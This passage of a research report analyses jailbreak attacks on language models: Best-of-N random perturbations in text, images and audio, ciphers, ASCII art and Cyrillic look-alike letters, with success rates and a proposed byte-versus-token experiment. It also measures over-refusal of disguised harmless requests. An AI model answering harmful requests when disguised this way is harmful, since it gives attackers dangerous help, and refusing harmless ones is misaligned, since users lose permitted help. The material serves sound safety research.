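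Schaeffer and colleagues found the same kind of law when models made repeated attempts at mathematics problems, which involve no attack and no refusal. The law reflects how unevenly difficulty is spread over a set of tasks. It can't show why any particular attempt succeeds, so it does little to help choose between tokenization and mismatched generalization.

The variation in how many attempts are needed seems to come largely from the requests. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts they took, and the rankings for different models mostly had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found something similar with a random search over known jailbreak techniques instead of spelling changes. Experts who chose the techniques did better than the random search on every model. But on the two most susceptible models, Grok and Gemini, both approaches succeeded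 most in the same subject areas, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

### What the random changes add

Repetition alone can get a harmful answer from a model, so Hughes and colleagues tested whether the changes mattered by also sending the same requests 500 times unchanged. In text, random changes reached success rates of 24% to 68% on three leading models, between 3.5 and 22 times as high as plain repetition. In audio, the rates were 3 times as high on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as high on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Repeating an unchanged image of the request never got a harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

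Best-of-N also worked at temperature 0. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 1 the model draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and at temperature 0 it takes the most likely one every time, apart from small computing differences. Repeating an unchanged prompt at temperature 0 achieves very little, because the model keeps giving nearly the same answer. Compared with temperature 1, Best-of-N's success rate in text fell by between 0.7 points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). On at least some models, therefore, the changes to the prompt can supply most of the randomness the attack needs.

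A successful prompt is often unreliable, however. Hughes and colleagues took text prompts that had worked and sent each one another 100 times, with these average rates of harmful answers:

| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
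| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

At temperature 0, most prompts worked either nearly every time or almost never. So for about half of the successful prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the random changes had made a harmful answer the most likely reply. For the others, a refusal was still the most likely reply, and the first success was partly luck.

The researchers found no pattern in which changes worked. Successful changes had no clear relation to the content of the request, and models shown lists of successful and failed prompts couldn't describe a difference between them. In audio, no single change worked on more than 4% of the 159 requests, or about six.

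### Variance as a third explanation

Hughes and colleagues conclude that Best-of-N works by adding variance. A model's answer is partly random, and small changes to the prompt make it vary more, so someone who samples enough answers will eventually get a harmful one. This explanation differs from the two considered so far because it doesn't require a region of input that safety training left out or depend on how the text is cut into tokens. Tokenization also can't explain the results in images and audio, where the altered request never passes through a text tokenizer.

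But if every attempt uses a fresh random change, the chance of success on one attempt is *m*, the average of *p* over all possible changes. The chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is then 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*, however widely *p* varies around *m*. Random changes can therefore do better than plain repetition only if they raise the average chance of a harmful answer on at least some requests.

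Variance alone can raise the average chance of a harmful answer when the original chance is tiny, because a chance close to zero can rise much further than it can fall. Suppose a plain request gets a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts, and a random change is equally likely to make this 100 times more likely or 100 times less likely. The chance becomes either one in 1,000 or one in 10 million, which averages to about one in 2,000. That is 50 times the original chance, even though half of the changes make a harmful answer less likely.

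Both accounts therefore predict a higher average, but they differ about the typical altered prompt. If safety training doesn't generalize to altered text, a model should refuse most altered requests noticeably less often than plain ones. If variance is the cause, the model should still refuse nearly all of them, but an attacker who makes many attempts will find the few exceptions.

The evidence mostly fits the second picture. When Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the distribution of *p* across requests and problems, its upper limit was usually around 0.01 or 0.1, so only a small share of attempts succeeded even on comparatively easy targets. Yet a prompt that had worked once worked again 15% to 46% of the time. Both results can hold if a request's altered versions differ greatly in how likely they are to succeed. For example, if one version in 100 has a 30% chance of success and the rest have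 none, a random attempt succeeds 0.3% of the time, while a successful prompt works again 30% of the time. Part of the difference may arise simply because the successful prompts include those for the easiest requests.

Biroli's experiments separate these sources of randomness more cleanly by drawing up to 300 answers to each of 100 altered versions of a request. Most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that the model looks up for each token. The tokens stayed the same, so different tokenization cannot have caused the failures. The formula also held in a check with altered characters. Drawing more answers to the same altered prompt eventually brought diminishing returns, as expected if some altered versions are much weaker than others.

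The weak versions could also be recognised from the model's internal state. In one model, a simple linear predictor using the state after the model had read a prompt, but before it wrote anything, accounted for 69% of the variation in success between altered versions of a request. The predictor worked best on the late layers and not at all on the input to the first layer, so the model seems to compute whatever decides the outcome while processing the request. The experiments covered only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and the main automatic judge was poor. In a blind check on one model, people agreed with 14% of its flags, compared with 79% of those from a second, stricter judge. But the main predictions about repeated attempts also held under the stricter judge.

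### The case for mismatched generalization

The findings on variance describe how failures are distributed, and mismatched generalization could still explain why they occur. Safety training has presumably covered only a tiny fraction of the ways to misspell, recapitalise or record a request. The model can understand nearly all of them, while its refusals may carry over to most but leave small, unpredictable gaps. As with the unusual token cuts, a useful harmful answer shows that the model's ability carried over to the altered request but its refusal did not.

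On this view, a network that learned refusal from limited examples could easily have an irregular boundary between refusing and answering. Random changes would sometimes cross it, so the lack of a pattern isn't a serious objection. Biroli's comparison of one model before and after instruction and safety training fits this. Before that training, the model had almost no resistance, and the median altered prompt got a flagged answer roughly half the time. Since the later training adds the resistance, it makes sense to ask how far that training generalizes.

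Variance alone also can't explain why some single changes work so broadly. *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025) applied one echo-like effect to spoken requests in six languages. The average attack success rate on five open models rose by 27.4 points, from about 6% to 34%. The rise was smallest in English, from about 2% to 18%. Such a large effect from a single attempt suggests that safety training did not cover this kind of input well, especially outside English.

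Better-protected models don't show such a broad weakness. In *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025), single edits to recordings raised the attack success rate on GPT-4o's audio version by no more than about 1.7 points. That agrees with the earlier finding that no single audio change worked on many requests. The developers of these models may have fixed the large weaknesses in audio, leaving only small, scattered ones that take many attempts to find.

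Some later models still have large gaps between media. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) compared a cipher presented in images with one presented in text. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the image version succeeded 40.9% of the time and the text version 10.7%. On GPT-5.2, the rates were 8.2% and 5.7%. The attack doesn't use random perturbation, but the results show that refusals in one medium may not carry over to another, which we would expect from mismatched generalization.

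Scattered gaps make the explanation much easier to defend. If any prompt that gets a harmful answer counts as outside the reach of safety training, no result could count against the explanation. The definition used here also requires a smaller harm gap. The Best-of-N success rates cover only harmful requests and combine thousands of attempts, so they can't show whether the gap shrinks. A better test would alter harmful requests and matched harmless ones in the same random ways, send each version once, and compare the harm gap with the one for unaltered text. If the gap barely changed, most of the attack's success would have to come from the number of attempts.

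## Whether the attacks would survive a switch to bytes

Best-of-N gets harmful answers through images and speech as well as typed text. That suggests an argument about models that read raw bytes:

1. Best-of-N works on requests in images and audio, which no text tokenizer cuts into pieces.
2. So a model can fail in this way without a text tokenizer.
3. So the same failures would probably persist in a byte-level model.

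The first two steps are well supported. The third is much weaker, because the image and audio tests differ from a byte-level text model in several ways that could matter.

### From images and audio to bytes

In their image tests, Hughes and colleagues used a short typed message to tell the model to follow the instructions in the picture. The tokenizer split that message into tokens, but the message stayed the same and only the picture varied randomly. In the audio tests the random variation was in the recording, so the first step of the argument holds.

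One clear case is enough for the second step, and there is another in text. Biroli's noisy prompts got harmful answers even though their tokens stayed the same.

But even if a failure can happen without a tokenizer, the tokenizer may still cause most of the failures in text. Suppose a randomly altered request gets a harmful answer once in 500 attempts from a token-based model and once in 2,000 from a byte-level one. The tokenizer would then be responsible for three quarters of the token-based model's harmful answers. Within 500 attempts, the attack would succeed 63% of the time on the token-based model and 22% of the time on the byte-level one. Within 10,000 attempts, those rates would rise to almost 100% and 99.3%, which would hide the tokenizer's effect.

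The third step also depends on image and audio models being free of the tokenizer's influence, and at least one of them isn't. DiVA, an open audio model on which Best-of-N succeeded for 87% of requests, is built on Llama 3 8B Instruct, which learned both language and refusal from tokenized text. Speech bypasses the tokenizer, but DiVA's refusals may still depend on internal patterns that ordinary tokens produce, and speech may reproduce those patterns imperfectly. A model that learned to refuse from bytes might not have this weakness. Outsiders can't check how far the same applies to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

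Image and audio models also segment their input. Vision models commonly cut a picture into a grid of small squares. If the squares are 16 pixels wide and a word starts 20 pixels from the left edge, its first letter begins 4 pixels into the second square. Moving the word 5 pixels to the right changes where the grid divides every letter. The image attack moved and resized the words, so it changed these divisions along with the words' appearance. The attack is evidence that models fail without a text tokenizer, but this kind of failure may still depend on some form of segmentation, and a plain byte-level model has no such grid.

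The pictures also contained written words, which the model had to read to answer. If the network represents those words internally much as it does typed ones, the image test is less independent of text than it seems.

Alternatively, developers may have given these models fewer safety examples in images and audio than in text. The failures would then come from thin coverage, and a byte-level model with plenty of text examples might do better. The success rates don't show whether this is the cause. With 7,200 attempts per request, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded for 87% of requests in text and 56% in images, and image attacks succeeded less often than text attacks on every model that Hughes and colleagues tested with both. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the success rate was about 10 percentage points higher for audio than for text. But random changes in different media have no common scale of strength, and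 models also give fewer useful answers when a picture is hard to read.

Success rises with the number of attempts in a similar way in all three media, but that doesn't help either, because similar curves can have quite different causes, as the mathematics problems showed.

So the argument refutes the claim that only a text tokenizer can produce Best-of-N failures. It also makes it somewhat more likely that these failures would persist in byte-level models, but by itself it is little help in estimating how large the problem would be. Studying byte-level models directly is a better way to estimate that.

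### What byte-level models do instead of tokenizing

The simplest design feeds the network one byte at a time, but even this involves a coding scheme. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) remark in *Bolmo* that UTF-8 is the tokenizer of such a model, with the 256 possible bytes as its vocabulary. A plain "a" is the single byte 97, while the mathematical bold "a" is four bytes, 240, 157, 144 and 154. A reader sees the same letter in both cases, but the model receives sequences that have no bytes in common.

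Models that group bytes into patches to save computation use three networks. A small one reads the bytes, a large one processes the patches, and another small one turns the result back into bytes.

The easiest way to make patches is to cut the text after every fourth byte. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026) compares a model that does this with a tokenizer-based one. Cutting this way splits "the lowest" into "the " + "lowe" + "st". Adding one space in front changes the patches to " the" + " low" + "est". A change at the start of a text moves every later boundary, much as a leading space changes a whole Base64 string.

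Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, let the text decide where patches begin. A small language model first estimates the probability *p*(*v*) of each possible next byte *v*, and from these its uncertainty, or entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

*H* is low when one byte is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. A new patch starts wherever *H* exceeds a set threshold. A second version starts a patch where *H* rises sharply from one byte to the next. In "George R.R. Martin", *H* is above the threshold at "G" and at the first "e", then stays below it for the rest of the name. "G" is therefore its own patch, and one long patch runs from "e" to the end of the name.

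The large network runs one step per patch, so this design uses more computation on text that is hard to predict. Encoded and misspelt text would presumably get shorter patches and more computation than ordinary prose.

For every position, the model also looks up learned values for the last three bytes, the last four, and so on up to eight. In the middle of a long text, changing a single byte alters 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 + 8 = 33 of these lookups, so a typo changes more than one of the model's inputs. Unlike a token-based model, though, the model still receives every other byte unchanged.

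H-Net, a 2025 design by Hwang, Wang and Gu, learns its boundaries together with everything else. As Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, explain, a first network turns each byte into a list of numbers that also reflects its context. A routing module then compares neighbouring lists *x* and *y* and computes

*p* = ½ (1 − cos(*x*, *y*))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The module puts a boundary between the two bytes if *p* is at least 0.5, so neighbouring bytes with similar internal states stay in one chunk and a sharp change starts a new one.

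Some byte-level models keep part of a tokenizer. Minixhofer and colleagues convert a finished token-based model to bytes with less than 1% of the usual pretraining data. At each byte, their model adds the byte's own values to those of the longest piece in the *old* vocabulary that ends there. With the small vocabulary from the start of the report, the "t" in "lowest" gets the values for "est", while the "t" in "lowEst" gets only those for "t". Capitalizing that one byte changes what the model looks up at three of the six positions. Minixhofer and colleagues say this feature isn't strictly necessary, since a larger first network can do the same job.

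Bao and colleagues go further and train an H-Net's routing module to reproduce the original tokenizer's boundaries. Those boundaries matter a good deal, since their byte-level version of Qwen3 4B scored 71.9 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, when they supplied the tokenizer's boundaries, and 66.8 when it used its own predictions. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) argues that byte-level approaches relocate tokenizer design more than they eliminate it, and the patch-based models support this.

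### How well byte-level models read altered text

Pagnoni and colleagues report that their byte-level models, with up to 8 billion parameters, are more robust to noisy input than token-based models. In other comparisons, the advantage is smaller or absent.

The cleanest comparison comes from fourteen models by Altıntaş and colleagues that differ only in their tokenizers. The researchers report the fraction of its accuracy that each model loses when the text changes, so 0.10 means the model lost a tenth of its correct answers. The table gives the results for some of the English tests and the average over every kind of change in all five languages. ByT5 is the tokenizer that uses raw bytes.

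| Tokenizer | Spelling and grammar errors | Typos and other noise | Scientific diagrams and notation | Styled Unicode letters | Average, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 (raw bytes) | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| XGLM | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
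| Mean of all fourteen | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Raw bytes did best on spelling and grammar errors. They were barely better than the mean on typos and other noise, and only 0.02 better overall. The most robust model used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with 32,000 entries whose design limits how many ways the same word can be split when its capitals or spacing change. For the kinds of changes Best-of-N makes, a more consistent tokenizer may help as much as switching to bytes.

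The byte-level model lost more than half of its accuracy on styled letters, such as mathematical bold. XGLM lost only 0.11 because its tokenizer first converts styled characters to plain ones. This protection has little to do with tokens or bytes, since a developer could add the same conversion in front of a byte-level model.

Altıntaş and colleagues report that replacing Llama's tokenizer with raw bytes reduced the average loss from 0.26 to 0.22, and so did keeping the tokenizer and enlarging the model from 1 billion to 7 billion parameters. These equal reductions cast some doubt on their conclusion that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than model size.

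In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, the byte-level model kept 71% of its score on altered programming problems, compared with 45% for the token-based model. A problem counts only if the model solves all five altered versions, so the altered scores measure the worst case, as Best-of-N does. But the models differed most on changes to spaces and indentation, and other changes renamed functions or reworded the instructions, so the result is weaker evidence about scrambled letters than it first appears.

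The tests by Bao and colleagues are more relevant to Best-of-N, because they used random capitals, all capitals, missing letters, repeated letters, and spaces between letters. They gave a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and its byte-level conversions questions from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage. It has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Their robustness score allows for that:

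score = 100 × (accuracy with noise − 25) / (clean accuracy − 25)

They then trained each model on noisy examples and tested it again.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Robustness score | Score after training on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with tokens | 73.8% | 54.1% | 59.7 | 68.7 |
| Reads bytes, writes tokens | 72.9% | 53.3% | 59.1 | 69.9 |
| Reads and writes bytes | 71.4% | 47.5% | 48.5 | 69.0 |

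Before the extra training, neither byte-level model was more robust than the original. With random capitals, the model that reads bytes and writes tokens scored 51.8% against the original's 53.8%, and with all capitals it scored more than four points lower. Bao and colleagues traced part of the problem to the routing module, which had learned to end a chunk just before each space. Spaces between letters therefore made it end a chunk after every letter, and missing spaces removed its usual cue.

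Training on noise raised the scores by 9 to 21 points and left the three models within about a point of each other. In this test, the examples in the training data mattered far more than the form of the input. The exception was text with spaces between the letters. On that text, the token-based model stayed at 46.6% after ten passes through the training data, while the model that reads bytes and writes tokens improved from 48.8% to 56.1%. This looks like a limit of the tokenizer that more examples didn't remove.

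These converted models began as token-based ones, so they may not show everything bytes can do. Models trained on bytes from the start are available, but the small ones score too low on the same test to be useful here. In *Going Deeper With Memories*, a Byte Latent Transformer with about 100 million parameters scored 28.8% on clean HellaSwag questions, 29.0% with letters missing and 27.4% with random capitals. By the formula above, its robustness score would be 105 for missing letters and 64 for random capitals. Neither score means much, because the gap between them comes from only 1.6 percentage points of accuracy and the model is less than 4 points above guessing on clean questions.

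None of these studies measured refusal, and no published study appears to compare refusals or jailbreaks in matched byte-level and token-based models. A model that recognises misspelt words more reliably could refuse more or less often. It is more likely to detect that a request is harmful, but it is also better able to answer the request if it doesn't refuse.

### Predictions for each attack

The table shows what switching to plain bytes would probably do if the safety training stayed in ordinary English. Every entry is an inference from the mechanisms and reading tests, since nobody has measured the outcomes.

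| Attack | Predicted effect of raw bytes | Main reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged text in unusual token cuts | Disappears | Each text has only one byte sequence | Very high |
| Small random changes (Best-of-N) | Persists, perhaps with more attempts per success | Each change disturbs less of the input, but safety training still covers few altered texts | Moderate |
| Leetspeak | Little change in refusal, easier reading for small models | Strong models already read and mostly refuse it | Moderate |
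| Base64 and letter ciphers | Persists, and could get worse | The text is still encoded, and access to single characters may help decoding | Fairly high that it persists, low that it gets worse |
| ASCII art | Little change | The model still has to work out rows and columns | Moderate |
| Requests in images and audio | No direct change | A text tokenizer never handled them | High |

A plain byte-level model can't have the weakness that Geh and colleagues found, but it is less clear whether patch-based models can. The Byte Latent Transformer calculates its patch boundaries in a separate step before the main network runs, so someone running an open copy could in principle replace them, though someone who can submit only text could not. Bao and colleagues supplied outside boundaries in some of their tests, for ordinary research reasons. Whether unusual boundaries would weaken refusal is unknown,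 but the five-point difference on MMLU makes it worth checking.

The best reason to expect some improvement against small random changes is that "lowEst" shares five of its six bytes with "lowest" but only one token. The low loss on spelling errors fits this. The modest results on general noise and the converted model's trouble with capitals are evidence against a large improvement. If the chance of a harmful answer per attempt fell to a quarter of its current level, an attacker would need about four times as many attempts for the same success rate, so the attack would be considerably harder but still possible.

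Cipher attacks are the ones that a switch to bytes could strengthen. When the Caesar cipher turns "cat" into "fdw", the bytes 99, 97, 116 become 102, 100, 119, so each number goes up by three. A tokenizer that joins any of the letters hides this pattern. Maliyawala and Lisal found that their byte-level model answered 53.7% of character-manipulation questions correctly, compared with 40.0% for its token-based counterpart, after both had the same extra training on the task. Minixhofer and colleagues also report a large gain in character understanding after converting a model to bytes.

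Better decoding could then raise the rate of harmful answers, as in the earlier ROT13 example from Wei and colleagues, even if the model were no more willing to answer the requests it understood.

There are reasons to doubt that this would happen on a large scale. Strong token-based models already decode the common ciphers almost perfectly, so bytes could add little there. Byte-level models may also recall fewer facts after training on the same amount of data, which would make their answers less useful. In the twin comparison, the byte-level model recalled 7.0% of a set of facts, and the token-based model recalled 16.5%. The risk is greatest for smaller models and rarer codes, where poor character-level reading still limits decoding.

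The switch should affect ASCII art least because, as the letter F example showed, bytes can restore even spacing but don't give the model a second dimension. The scientific tests by Altıntaş and colleagues included diagrams drawn in typed characters, and the byte-level model's loss of 0.29 was close to the mean of 0.28. Entropy-based patches might even bring back the uneven spacing in the main network, because a long run of the same symbol is easy to predict and would tend to fall into one patch.

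A switch to bytes would also remove a warning sign that takes little compute to check. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes detecting disguised prompts by counting characters per token, because a tokenizer breaks unfamiliar text into many short pieces. In the report's small vocabulary, "lowest" averages three characters per token and "l0w3st" averages one. With bytes, both have one character per byte, so the count no longer distinguishes them. However, a developer could keep a tokenizer just for this filter, and the lengths of learned patches might carry similar information.

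### An experiment that could settle it

Each model in the four-model test outlined at the start of the report reads either tokens or bytes and has either narrow or wide safety training. Making the comparison fair takes some care, but recent byte-level studies provide most of what is needed.

Maliyawala and Lisal's experiment is a good template for pretraining. Their two models had the same width and depth in the main network, were trained on the same 10 billion bytes in the same order, and used nearly the same amount of computation. But they had only about 350 million parameters and very little knowledge, and each was trained only once. A refusal experiment needs models that can hold a conversation, probably with several billion parameters, and repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance. It would also benefit from a third type of model with learned patches. If plain bytes and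 learned patches gave different results, the vocabulary alone could not be the explanation.

The models must then read each form of text about equally well, as measured by harmless questions instead of bits per byte. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared bits per byte with scores on four tests for models with 85 different tokenizers, and even the strongest correlation, −0.30, accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. If one model can't read Base64, the researchers could train all of them on harmless encoded text before safety training.

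Most of the experiment could use harmless topics. The researchers could train the models to refuse questions about birds and answer similar ones about fish, so that "How long does a heron live?" gets a refusal and "How long does a salmon live?" gets an answer. The refusal rate for birds minus the rate for fish would stand in for the harm gap. Because the questions have known answers, the researchers could easily check whether a model that fails to refuse also understood the question. A smaller test with real harmful requests should follow, because models learn something about harm during pretraining but don't learn that questions about birds are forbidden.

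Each pair of questions would appear in plain English, with random changes, in a cipher, and as ASCII art, along with the control for the instructions described earlier. Reliably detecting a fall in refusals from 90% to 80% requires about 200 forbidden questions per model, over six times the 32 in the original Base64 study.

For random changes, the useful comparison is the average chance that each model answers on a single attempt, since thousands of attempts could bring both close to 100%.

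Prompt length also needs a limit. Maliyawala and Lisal found that their token-based model needed 0.600 bits per byte to predict program code within the length it had trained on, but 0.843 when they gave it longer stretches. Testing on the longer stretches was enough to make bytes appear better than tokens, when tokens were clearly better. Encoded prompts are long, so a similar mistake could easily look like a failure of refusal.

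The results might well differ between attacks. For example, the tokenizer could explain failures on random capitals but not on Base64.

Researchers could first run tests that need less compute, measuring the harm gap in existing models before and after conversion to bytes. Minixhofer and colleagues report that a converted byte-level model can gain the effects of its token-based original's later training without further training of its own, and Bao and colleagues have trained a byte-level student from an instruction-following Llama model. Tests on such models would show whether refusals learned from tokens survive a change to bytes, a narrower question than whether a model trained on bytes would refuse more reliably.

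The models in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* allow an even closer comparison because they train on a mixture of tokens and raw bytes. The version that uses an ordinary tokenizer can read the same text in either format. Researchers could give this model safety training in tokens only, then send it the same plain-English requests as bytes. If it understood the requests but stopped refusing them, the only difference between the two conditions would be whether safety training had covered the input format, since the text and the network would be the same.

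## Whether refusal follows harm or appearance

Suppose the model in that last test kept refusing harmful requests when they arrived as bytes. Its safety training might have carried over to the new format, or the model might have started refusing everything in bytes, including a question about baking bread. We can't distinguish these cases by testing only harmful requests.

The harm gap can show whether refusal follows harm or appearance, because it subtracts the refusal rate on matched harmless requests from the rate on harmful ones. A model that refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests in a cipher and 5 of 100 harmless ones has a gap of 0.90. A model that refuses 95 of each has a gap of 0, but a benchmark made only of harmful requests gives both models the same score.

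Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the prompt and found only one that reported refusals of harmless prompts transformed the same way. In that paper, Handa and colleagues rewrote 50 harmful requests to make them safe but kept the alarming vocabulary, then encoded them with five ciphers. The open model gpt-oss-20b wrongly treated up to 40% of them as unsafe.

### Look-alike letters

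Zhang and colleagues measured how often four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters refused 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. Their main disguise swaps 21 Latin letters for Cyrillic letters that look the same. In "cat", for example, it replaces the c and the a but not the t, so the word looks unchanged but its bytes go from 99, 97, 116 to 209, 129, 208, 176, 116. They also put each disguised request inside a template, a short English text that tells the model about the encoding and asks the model to work with it.

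| Model | Harmful requests refused, plain → look-alike | Harmless requests refused, plain → look-alike | Harm gap, plain → look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% → 99% | 10% → 99% | 0.82 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% → 91% | 11% → 30% | 0.81 → 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% → 93% | 16% → 48% | 0.79 → 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38% → 91% | 1% → 63% | 0.37 → 0.28 |

Llama refused 99 of the harmless requests, so its refusals no longer depended on harm, while Qwen still answered 70. These results differ sharply from those on harmful requests alone, where Llama looks like the safest of the four models and Mistral looks about as safe as Qwen.

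Decoding failures don't explain the difference. The models could decode 88% to 98% of the disguised harmful requests and about the same share of the harmless ones, except for Tülu 3, which decoded 88% of the harmful requests and 78% of the harmless ones.

The tokenizer doesn't explain the difference in gap between Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 8B either. Both started from the same pretrained model, so they presumably split the disguised text into the same tokens, yet one had a gap of 0.00 and the other 0.45. The difference must come mainly from what their developers did after pretraining, though unfamiliar tokens could still have lowered both gaps.

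Llama answered almost none of the harmful requests disguised in one unusual alphabet, so in the ordinary sense the attack failed. But a refusal that depends on a prompt's appearance is unreliable, because an attacker can change the appearance. When Zhang and colleagues used mathematical bold letters instead, Llama refused only 59% of the harmful requests, along with 41% of the harmless ones.

Refusal rates on harmful requests can be misleading without the rates on harmless ones. Tülu 3 refused harmful requests at a rate of 0.93 with look-alike letters and 0.44 with bold ones, but its refusals of harmless requests fell almost as much. The gap between the two rates therefore changed little, from 0.42 with look-alike letters to 0.38 with bold ones. Qwen's gap with bold letters was 0.77, close to its gap in plain text. The effect of encoding on refusal depends on the combination of model and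 alphabet, so no single figure can describe it.

The judge model also counted replies as refusals if they repeated the request or missed the point. For the look-alike letters, leaving out the replies that repeated the request barely changed the gaps. But when two other models checked a sample of the judge's refusals, one classified 63% of them as repetition or irrelevance, and the other 49%. Some of Llama's 99 "refusals" of harmless requests may therefore be muddled replies rather than actual refusals.

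### The template without the disguise

A disguised prompt differs from a plain one in its letters and in the template around them. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues put the same template around requests in ordinary letters. The total loss then splits into two parts:

loss = (plain gap − template gap) + (template gap − disguised gap)

The first part is the effect of the template, and the second is the additional effect of the letters. These figures come from a separate run, so they differ slightly from those above.

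| Model | Plain gap | Template, ordinary letters | Template, look-alike letters | Loss from template | Loss from letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

On Llama, the template accounts for 0.67 of the total loss of 0.84. Even with no letters altered, it raised refusals of harmless requests from 10% to 83%. On Qwen, the template had almost no effect, and the altered letters caused nearly all of the loss.

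Neither explanation easily accounts for Llama's result. The template is ordinary English in ordinary tokens, so the tokenizer can't be responsible, and it isn't the new form of writing that mismatched generalization usually involves. One guess is that Llama's safety training included prompts that announce an encoding, nearly always with a refusal as the right answer, and that the model learned to refuse the announcement itself. Llama Guard's tendency to flag harmless questions that resemble known attacks would fit this. The failure would still count as mismatched generalization under the definition used here, because the model can read the request but its refusals no longer depend on whether the request is harmful. In this case, though, the examples missing from safety training would be harmless prompts rather than harmful ones.

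The control has two weaknesses. It tells the model to expect an encoding that isn't there, which could confuse the model into a reply that the judge scores as a refusal. It also lacks a condition that uses look-alike letters without the template. The template alone left Llama with a gap of only 0.16, so the letters could not shrink it much further. Without the template, they might have reduced the gap by much more than 0.17.

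Qwen's result doesn't show that the tokenizer is the cause either, because swapping in Cyrillic look-alikes changes both the letters and the tokens, raising the number of tokens per character about fourfold. A cleaner test would keep the template and the ordinary letters but feed in each character as its own token, which gives roughly the same number of tokens as the look-alikes. If Qwen's gap fell as far as it did with the Cyrillic letters, the change in token splitting alone would be enough to explain the loss. Testing a byte-level model would be less conclusive, because the swap also changes the bytes.

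### The gap through the stages of Tülu 3

Tülu 3's developers released a checkpoint from each stage of post-training, so Zhang and colleagues could track both gaps across stages with the same pretrained model throughout.

| After this stage | Plain: harmful / harmless refused | Gap | Look-alike: harmful / harmless refused | Gap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 1.00 / 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.99 / 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
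| Comparing better and worse answers | 0.96 / 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.96 / 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.94 / 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Between the first stage and the last, the plain gap rose by 0.25 and the look-alike gap by 0.26, so the shortfall barely changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from answering more harmless requests. Refusals of harmful requests in look-alike letters fell from 0.99 to 0.94, so a benchmark without harmless requests would have shown no progress or a slight decline.

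The plain-text baseline matters just as much. An early version of the analysis lacked it. Refusals of disguised harmless requests fell, and Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that training was specifically improving how the model handled encoded prompts. They withdrew that claim when they saw that refusals had also fallen in plain text.

The description of the two gaps as rising in parallel fits the endpoints but not the stages between. The plain gap rose almost entirely in the second stage, while the look-alike gap rose mostly in the third. Each refusal rate is based on 100 requests, so differences below about 0.15 could be chance, and the mismatch in the middle stages may be too. The close match at the end may also be partly luck.

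Still, the disguised gap more than doubled with no change of tokenizer. The training examples were probably mostly in ordinary letters. If so, some of their effect carried over to disguised text, which the simplest version of mismatched generalization doesn't predict. Judging by the template control, the template accounts for about three quarters of Tülu 3's loss, so most of the remaining shortfall probably has little to do with letters or tokens.

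It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models. None of the four models could read Base64, so we can't tell from these results whether GPT-4 and Claude refused Base64 requests in 2023 because of the requests' content or their appearance. Zhang and colleagues also chose their encodings and thresholds using the same 200 requests they report results on, which could make the results look better than they are.

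### Two signals inside the model

Refusal rates can't show why a model answers a disguised harmful request. The model might fail to detect the harm, or it might detect the harm and answer anyway. To distinguish these cases, researchers examine the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes at each token.

The usual method is to average the states for harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones, which gives a direction. Suppose each state had two numbers instead of thousands, and harmful prompts averaged (5, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). The direction would be (4, 0), so only the first number would matter, and a new prompt at (4, 3) would look harmful because 4 is closer to 5 than to 1. Researchers can also add the direction to a model's state, or remove it, and see how the model's behavior changes.

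*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. These results left open whether the direction represents harm or only refusal.

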